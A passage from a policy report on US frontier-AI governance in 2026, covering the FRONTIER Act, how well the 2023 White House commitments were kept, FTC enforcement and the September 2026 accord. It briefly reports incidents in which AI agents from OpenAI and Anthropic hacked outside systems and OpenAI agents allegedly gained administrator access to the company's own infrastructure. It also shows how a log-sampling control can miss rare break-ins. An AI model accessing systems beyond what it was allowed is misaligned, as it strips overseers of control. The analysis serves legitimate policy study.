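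Two of the earlier Californian cases show what the FRONTIER Act would change. In the invented case, a company gained $20 million and risked a $2 million fine by skipping a promised test to release its model four weeks early. If a court treated the missing test as a violation lasting 28 days, the federal penalty could reach $28 million, more than the company gained. The bill would also make "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face within 72 hours, though the bill does not define loss of control.

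The bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no end date. States could no longer "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks. Those subjects are the core of all three state frontier laws. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since whistleblower protection is not among the preempted subjects.

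California might argue that "new" excludes obligations already in force when Congress acts, while developers would reply that it covers any state duty beyond the federal ones. If the developers won, the bill would create the same gap as the June draft, since companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules if they opted in.

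The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### What the bills take from the 2023 promises

Either bill would write more of the 2023 commitments into law than Biden's order did, since the order required only disclosure. Under both bills, large developers would have to follow their published procedures for testing models and protecting weights, and frontier developers would have to publish reports on new models and tell the government about serious incidents. These requirements would cover at least part of commitments 1, 2, 3 and 6.

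Neither bill's frontier provisions require companies to keep their commitments to offer bounties for finding flaws, do research on bias and privacy, or work on problems such as climate change. Both bills define catastrophic risk much as California does, so their testing duties don't cover discrimination, although promise 1 did.

The June draft would even have weakened existing law on marking AI-made media. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of a California watermarking law, Roll Call reported. In place of that binding state rule, the draft required a federal centre to develop voluntary guidelines on labels and watermarks, the same subject as promise 5. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption would probably not affect the California law.

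Both bills draw most directly on SB 53, not the White House list. They use SB 53's computing threshold and its two figures for catastrophic harm, and the FRONTIER Act repeats much of its definition of a deceptive model. If Congress passes such a law, the companies' promises will have reached federal legislation by way of the Seoul commitments and California's law. The federal law would also be more likely than any before it to trigger the expiry clause, though companies could dispute whether it covers "substantially the same issues" when it leaves out half the list.

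### Did the promises give anyone a reason not to legislate?

The best evidence that the commitments were a substitute for regulation comes from OpenAI. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that AI companies work with the federal government through a voluntary partnership and receive relief from state AI laws. In August it asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. SB 53 as passed contains no such general exemption.

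OpenAI was offering voluntary agreements as a reason not to apply binding state rules. But these agreements were newer and more specific than the 2023 commitments, and the EU code is backed by a law. OpenAI had also told Wiener in 2024 that Washington should regulate frontier AI, so it was objecting partly to who would write the rules. The March proposal shows that a company can ask for a single federal approach and also want that approach to be voluntary.

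The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing the Senate for the ten-year moratorium. Anthropic opposed it. Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that month that the moratorium was "too blunt", and proposed a federal transparency law instead. He argued for the law on the grounds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily but might lose the incentive to do so as models became more powerful.

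The Trump administration has come closest to treating voluntary measures as sufficient. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies. Days before the draft appeared in June, Trump signed his order for voluntary reviews of new models. This supports reading Trump's 2026 policy as a substitute for regulation, but not Biden's 2023 deal, which the Trump administration does not seem to have used as a reason to oppose a law.

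The evidence from Congress is even thinner. Carter (2026), in *AI regulation in Congress stalls amid party divisions*, reported that leaders were split over whether companies should police themselves, as well as over preemption and child protection. Support for self-policing could rest on the companies' promises, but it could equally come from a general dislike of regulation. Obernolte and Trahan treated the voluntary reviews as incomplete. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the reviews "an important step" and then asked whether the country's laws could keep up.

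Four other explanations for the missing law have more support.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party could pass an AI law alone. Republicans who dislike regulation had reason to reject the June draft, and so did Democrats who thought it too weak.

The disagreement over preemption has probably done the most damage since 2025. Industry would accept a federal law mainly to get rid of state laws, while safety groups will give up state laws only for a strong federal one. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state laws. Preemption was one reason Carson and his allies opposed the June draft. The success of the state laws has therefore given companies a reason to want federal legislation, but has also made it harder to agree on.

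**Lobbying.** By late 2025, opponents and supporters of state regulation were fighting a $150 million campaign, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. ARI, with money from donors concerned about AI safety, backed state laws because it expected them to pass faster than federal ones. In June 2026 it ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. One side has lobbied against strict rules, while the other has opposed preemption, the concession needed to get any federal rules.

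Supporters of the moratorium argued that state rules would slow American companies down in their competition with China. The same argument applies to strict federal rules, and people could have made it even if the companies had promised nothing in 2023.

None of these depends on the 2023 commitments. If the companies had never signed, Congress would still have been divided over preemption, and Republicans would still have worried about China. The stopgap reading therefore fits Congress in 2025 and 2026 better than the substitute reading does. Some senators may have privately thought the promises were good enough, but they would have had little reason to say so publicly.

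### After the November elections

McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by September 2026 the summer's incidents had made more lawmakers willing to regulate AI, but not quickly. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) described the chance of action before the midterm elections as essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. On 29 September the Senate blocked a bill from Mark Warner. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the midterms concerned the cost of electricity.

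Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but doubted that AI had decided many races. Democrats will choose which bills get a hearing, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass.

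Unlike Obernolte and Trahan's proposal, the first major House proposal after the election would let states adopt stronger protections than its own. On 19 November, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling". It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency from frontier developers, and it includes civil penalties and a power to stop dangerous models in an emergency. Jacobs wanted a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

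Jacobs and her colleagues were still taking advice on the bill's text. Leaving state laws in place should win over groups that opposed the June draft, and Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican accepts it. But it denies industry the override of state laws it most wanted from a federal law, and it conflicts with the White House's position that states should not regulate AI development at all.

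## Whether companies kept the promises while no federal law applied

The absence of a federal law would matter less if companies kept the 2023 commitments anyway. But besides setting rules, a law usually lets somebody check on companies and penalise those that disobey. To substitute for a law, the commitments would have to provide some of that checking and enforcement too.

### How sixteen companies scored

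Wang, Huang and colleagues made the first full check on all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Each company got one point or none on each indicator, making 480 scores in all.

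The researchers accepted as evidence only what companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, safety frameworks and product policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They considered this fairer because each company controls what it publishes. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

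Two of the researchers independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Had both scored at random, they would have agreed on about half, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the promises' vague wording.

The average company scored 54%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

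The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Signing early probably doesn't explain the gap. Six of the seven July signatories also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and those six had the highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the forum and scored 36.7%, below the September average. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better.

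Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17% in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%. The figures differ because Palantir has all three points on weights in the longer version of the paper, but the summary lists it among the eleven companies with none. Either average is the lowest for any of the eight promises.

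### Silence or a broken promise?

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public document. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it without telling anyone. Only the sixth promise, on public reports, required companies to publish information about what they had done. How much a company's silence suggests therefore depends on the promise:

| Promise | Average score | What a company's silence suggests |
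|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 35% | Little, because companies can test models without publishing the results |
| 2. Information sharing | 53% | Little, because companies often share such information in confidence |
| 3. Protection of weights | 17% or 23% | Little, because details of security can help thieves |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Probably a failure, because outsiders can't use a bounty programme they haven't heard of |
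| 5. Marking of AI-made media | 92% | Few companies lost points here, and half made no sound or images to mark |
| 6. Public reports | 64% | A failure if the promise covered the model, because the promise was to publish |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 55% | Hard to say, because the promise is so vague |
| 8. Public benefit | 35% | Probably some neglect, because companies like to advertise such work |

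The most direct evidence of broken promises therefore concerns public reports. Only five of the sixteen companies had published safety evaluations of their flagship models, and all five had signed in July. But a company could answer that the promise didn't cover its flagship, because the model was no stronger than the 2023 frontier or than the company's own earlier best model.

The study's scoring can also make companies look better than they are. A company that generated no audio or images got all four points for marking them, which added 13 percentage points to its total, as much as Apple's entire score. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned a point on protecting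 children for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

On other points the researchers applied a stricter standard than the companies did. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, but the researchers wanted evidence that it also shared information that wasn't public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but didn't say it covered AI systems, so it got no point for outside reports of flaws.

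MIT Technology Review had reached similar conclusions earlier, according to Wang and colleagues. In 2024 the magazine asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and reporting publicly.

Neither check shows what companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI and Google were already testing their models in July 2023, so they might have scored well anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises report on their progress, for instance after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the promises changed anything. The White House did not ask for such a report in 2023.

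### Late reports and changed policies

Disputes since the study have mostly been about safety reports and companies' own policies. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and described the release as experimental. It published a model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

It is hard to prove that either company broke the sixth promise. The promise sets no deadline, so a report published three weeks after a model's release may still comply. Within a week of the White House deal, Morar and Trivedi (2023) had asked for target dates for public reports in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, because they thought competition would otherwise push transparency aside. It is also unclear whether the promise applied to GPT-4.1, because the July text covers models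 more powerful than the "current" frontier. If "current" means July 2023, a model stronger than GPT-4 needed a report. If it means the day of release, OpenAI could skip the report for any model weaker than the best one already available.

OpenAI did publish a safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the first complaint under SB 53. The company's defence depended on the model being unable to act on its own for long periods, but it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI considered the wording of its safety framework ambiguous, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that had sponsored the law, did not. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

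Anthropic openly dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training a model if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. It made the change when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Futurism reported. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The pledge was not one of the eight White House promises, but the episode shows how competition can weaken a voluntary commitment even at a company that scored 80%.

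In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. It keeps this separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as its voluntary view of best practice. Anthropic can therefore commit to more in the voluntary policy than the law requires, but it can also weaken that policy without changing the compliance framework.

The events of 2026 also show that a good score on disclosure reveals little about security. OpenAI had scored two points out of three on protecting weights, but the researchers could check only whether it had published a description of its controls, not whether the controls worked. In November 2026 the California Attorney General alleged that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents had attacked the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state has not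 proved this, and it did not allege that weights were stolen.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

Four days after the deal, the legal commentary *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the promises as claims made to consumers and take action against a company that broke them. Senior people from each company had affirmed the promises in public at the White House, and several companies had repeated them on their own websites.

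Falsely claiming to follow a voluntary scheme can be illegal, and the FTC has acted against such claims before. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for moving Europeans' data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that falsely claimed to follow the advertising industry's own rules.

The legal test is whether a company made a material claim, omission or practice that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains. Suppose a July signatory released a model stronger than anything on the market without asking any outside expert to test it. The FTC would have to show that:

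1. the company told consumers, directly or by implication, that outsiders would test such models
2. the promise covered this model, and nobody outside the company tested it
3. a reasonable consumer would have taken the company to mean that such tests would happen
4. the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The second step might be easier for the FTC than for academic researchers, because the FTC can demand internal documents. The last step could be harder. A customer choosing a chatbot may care whether it is safe, but probably not who guards its weights. This step is easier when the promise is explicit, because the FTC presumes that explicit claims are material.

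Many of the promises are vague. A company that promised to "prioritise" research on societal risks can point to almost any research, and one that promised to "develop" watermarking tools can say it is still developing them. The commentary acknowledged this but argued that the FTC looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary person, not at how a contract lawyer would interpret it. It considered the promises on testing and public reports definite enough to enforce already.

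The net impression test helps the FTC more when a promise is worded evasively than when it leaves something out. If a company tests for two days and then releases its model, the FTC can't easily call this a breach, because the company never said how long it would test. The precedents also offer limited guidance, because Safe Harbor had published requirements that a company either met or didn't, and most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have seldom tested its reasoning.

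The FTC does not appear to have brought any case over the 2023 commitments. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* quotes the agency as telling companies that sell access to AI models to honour commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", but that warning mainly concerned customers' data.

DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases on AI between April 2025 and February 2026, all over allegedly deceptive marketing. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a shift from broad theories that treat AI tools themselves as a problem towards concrete misrepresentations. A clear breach of a clear safety promise could still fit that approach. But the FTC's main AI proposal of 2026 instead concerns companies that steer a model's answers towards undisclosed aims, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy*.

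States have nearly identical powers over deceptive claims, and they have been quicker to use them against OpenAI. In June 2026 Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). California's suit in November made a similar charge about how securely OpenAI tested its models. Both suits concern what OpenAI said about its own products and testing, which suggests that a company's specific assurances are easier to sue over than a list of principles it shares with fifteen other companies.

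### Have the promises expired?

A company accused of breaking a 2023 promise might reply that the promise has expired. The signatories intended their promises to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, and several jurisdictions have since adopted binding rules on some of those issues.

The word "regulations" seems to include statutes such as SB 53 as well as detailed agency rules. In ordinary speech, it covers any binding rules. The White House had also said it wanted legislation, and it would be odd for the promises to outlast the legislation they were meant to lead to. One could still argue from a very literal reading that only agency rules would end the promises, because elsewhere in the same paragraph the White House text refers to "existing laws and regulations", as if these were two different things.

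Biden's executive order was the first measure that might have triggered the clause. But its reporting duties, which took effect in early 2024, covered only three of the eight promises, and Apple still joined the commitments that July. If the order did trigger the clause, the promises ended in early 2024, and nothing in the text of the commitments would have revived them when Trump revoked the order a year later. A company would then have been free of its promises for most of the period in which researchers were scoring it.

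SB 53 and the EU's rules have a stronger claim because they are in force now, while the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

| Promise | Case that binding rules now cover it | Case that they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | EU law requires it for the most capable models, and California requires a framework for catastrophic risks | California prescribes no particular test and leaves out bias |
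| 2. Information sharing | Companies must report serious incidents to authorities in California and the EU | Neither set of rules creates the exchange between developers that companies promised |
| 3. Protection of weights | California makes large developers follow their published security measures, and EU law requires protection against attack | In California the company chooses the measures |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Hardly any | Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require bounties, contests or prizes |
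| 5. Marking of AI-made media | EU law has required machine-readable marks since August 2026, and California has a separate law | No federal rule requires it |
| 6. Public reports | California requires a public report with each new frontier model | The risk summaries cover catastrophes, not wider effects on society |
| 7. Research on societal risks | General laws on privacy and discrimination deal with some of the same harms | They don't require companies to do research |
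| 8. Public benefit | Hardly any | Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require work on climate change, cancer or education |

Whether the clause has taken effect depends largely on whether the promises expire together or separately. The text refers to "these voluntary commitments" as a group, which suggests that they expire together. If so, they probably have not expired, because binding rules barely cover three of the eight. If each promise can expire separately, the third and sixth are the most likely to have expired for a large frontier developer in California, and the fifth for a company whose image generator is sold in Europe.

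The answer could also differ by signatory. A small developer such as Stability probably falls below the revenue threshold for most of California's duties. Adobe and Salesforce earn enough, but may never have trained a model above the computing threshold. If a company falls outside these laws, regulation has not replaced its promise.

It is also unclear whether state rules count or only federal ones. The companies made their promises to the American president, and the July preamble described them as a step towards binding obligations from the federal government, which supports counting only a federal law. But the clause doesn't mention Congress or Washington, and when California requires a company to publish a report, people everywhere can read it.

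No signatory appears to have tried to use the clause or announced that its commitments have ended. Anthropic came closest to appearing to end its commitments. In November 2024 its website listed the White House commitments among its voluntary commitments, but by March 2025 the company had removed material about them, as the Midas Project noticed. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, then said that Anthropic still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

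All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* quotes a statement Anthropic gave to TechCrunch: "We remain committed to the voluntary AI commitments established under the Biden Administration." Anthropic made that statement after Trump had revoked the executive order, so it evidently did not think that either the order or the change of president had ended its promises.

Anthropic has been less specific since SB 53 took effect. In July 2026 it wrote that it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments in general, which it could have written whether or not it thought the law had replaced some of them. Its 2025 statement is more useful for holding the company to the White House list. If the FTC brought a case, it could cite that recent, explicit assurance instead of arguing about what seven companies intended in 2023.

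## The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch at the White House, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page set of voluntary promises, the 2026 accord. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had made them too but did not sign the 2026 accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos were at the lunch, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

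Trump posted the text online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, though news reports also call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" here means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Trump had signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

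### Four layers of control

Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
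3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards as models improve.

The second and fourth layers address the risk that executives will dismiss internal safety warnings. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, a warning like that should reach a board committee as well as the executives who want to release the model.

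According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a control requires staff to read a random 1% of the logs that the company's agents produce during tests. If five logs in a thousand show a break-in, the staff have about a 5% chance of reading any of the five. The auditor could still report that the control works, because the staff are reading 1% of the logs. Illinois's compulsory audits will have a similar limit.

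The accord also gives government testers no role. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the companies did not promise to publish them or send them to any public authority. Customers and the public would therefore have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor had found, although the signatories wrote that the four layers would give both groups confidence in the technology.

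### A draft from Meta's chief executive

The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections and followed a series of break-ins that summer, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems. By mid-September technology executives were calling for regulation, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

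The White House negotiated the 2023 commitments, but the 2026 text began with one of the companies. Stan summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg came up with the idea while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped gather support. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

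A company that writes the first draft can choose promises it expects to keep easily. It also needs its rivals to agree, and Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". That may explain why the text contains no numbers and defines so little. Microsoft and Amazon still did not join, though both signed the 2023 commitments, which suggests that they had no general objection to voluntary promises.

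### The 2023 and 2026 texts compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Sixteen by July 2024 | Six |
| Models covered | Mostly models stronger than those already available | Frontier models in training and deployment, without a definition |
| Subjects | Weapons, cyber risks, bias, AI-made media, research on societal risks, public benefit and others | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter systems in unintended ways |
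| Outside checks | Outside experts help to red-team models, and outsiders can report flaws | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Publication | A public report on each significant new model | None promised |
| Deadlines | None | None in the text; the companies agreed dates in December |
| Penalties | None | None |
| Relation to law | The White House wanted new laws, and the companies intended the promises to last until regulations came into force | Codification "may make sense" over time |

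The accord's provisions for outside checks are better than those in the 2023 commitments. It should also apply to models the companies already have, most of which the July 2023 text left out. But it has no replacement for the public reports on new models, and it doesn't cover bias or the marking of AI-generated media.

The two texts differ most on legislation. In July 2023 the White House wrote that managing AI would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". The 2026 wording is much more tentative: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Nobody committed to proposing or supporting a law.

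Still, the 2026 sentence about codification could be more useful to a legislator in one respect, because the six company leaders signed it. The White House wrote the 2023 statement alone, in a preamble to the companies' list. A senator could quote the 2026 sentence to any of the six who called a compulsory audit unreasonable.

A law limited to "these steps" would be weaker than California's SB 53 in some ways, because the steps don't include publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents to the state or protecting whistleblowers. It would be stronger on outside audits, which California doesn't require. If Congress codified the accord and overrode the state laws, companies might have to tell the public less than they do now.

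The signatories also wrote that they were committed to the controls whether or not a law required them. The accord therefore has no equivalent of the 2023 expiry clause, and a company could not easily claim that a new law had released it from its commitments.

### What happened in Congress that day

Senator Mark Warner had a much stricter proposal. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explained in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The bill's main provisions, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), were:

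- an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which would set enforceable technical standards and security controls
- access for the board to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
- safety plans at frontier developers
- reports of safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security

The 45 days would have been compulsory. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Trump's June 2026 order only invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before release, while a separate Warner bill would require 21 days' access for the National Security Agency.

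Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to Warner's request. He said the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He argued that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. He said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

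Roll Call did not report the accord among Cruz's reasons, and the White House did not publish the text until later in the day. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* that Warner had planned to make his request five days earlier. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had also stalled before the lunch. It is therefore hard to blame the accord for either failure. Cruz's objection also does not show how the Senate would have voted, since one senator was enough to stop the bill.

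Johnson's remarks are better evidence that the accord made legislation seem less urgent. Outside the White House after the lunch, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to any legislation. Instead, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. As Speaker, he has great influence over which bills the House votes on, so for a promise to prevent a law, it would have to satisfy someone like him.

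However, Johnson gave other reasons for not having a bill. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". He did not say that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. His remarks are stronger evidence that the 2026 accord was a substitute for regulation than anything in the American record is for the 2023 deal, but they do not prove it.

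### "Morally binding", or a start

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". When a reporter asked why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused the models. Duball noted that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

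Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety because of Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean Sacks considered the job done.

Two signatories made more modest claims for the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that the companies might do more, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Amodei, who had been calling for the industry to slow down, also called it only "a start". He said that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still being discussed. The accord left Zuckerberg free to pursue better audits next, and Amodei the law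 he had been requesting since 2023.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Cato was judging the accord as a form of self-regulation, so it did not object to the lack of a law.

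For others it was the main objection. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the competitive race between developers could reduce AI's harms. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their shareholders' profits. The question was a practical one because Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public.

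Senator Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the moratorium on state AI laws, came closer to seeing the accord as a bridge. He doubted that one meeting could settle AI regulation, but thought the government could bring companies together to find out which "self-imposed regs" they could work under, perhaps with some form of certification. Josh Hawley did not want to wait for that, and argued the same day in the *Washington Post* for mandatory national security tests before companies release models.

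Duball called the accord a stopgap while Congress was at an impasse, but added that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The accord may end up filling the time before a law, even though Trump was not waiting for one. The industry's closeness to the administration may also explain his opposition. For example, The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

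### The December deadlines

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the Force's members. The 2023 deal had not assigned any official body to follow up on the promises. After meeting the Force, the six companies agreed to a set of dates, which the White House published on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

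| Deadline | Commitment | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and its power to delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
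| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | What the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet or finds a failure |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to settle its minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have little to check the company against. The board committee should meet by the day the standards are due, so its first compliance review could also have little to cover. Neither problem is serious if auditors stay on and committees keep meeting, but the published dates don't require that.

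The dates make part of the accord easy to check. After 31 December, anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors. A company that falsely claimed to have hired one would also be easier to sue for deception than one that broke a vague promise from 2023. The auditors should start work at least a year before Illinois's audit requirement takes effect in January 2028.

No bill to codify the accord's four layers appears to have followed by early December. A new bill was less necessary for auditing because the FRONTIER Act already included a compulsory yearly audit. Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner said he would keep pushing his own bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the elections.

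### From the first deal to the second

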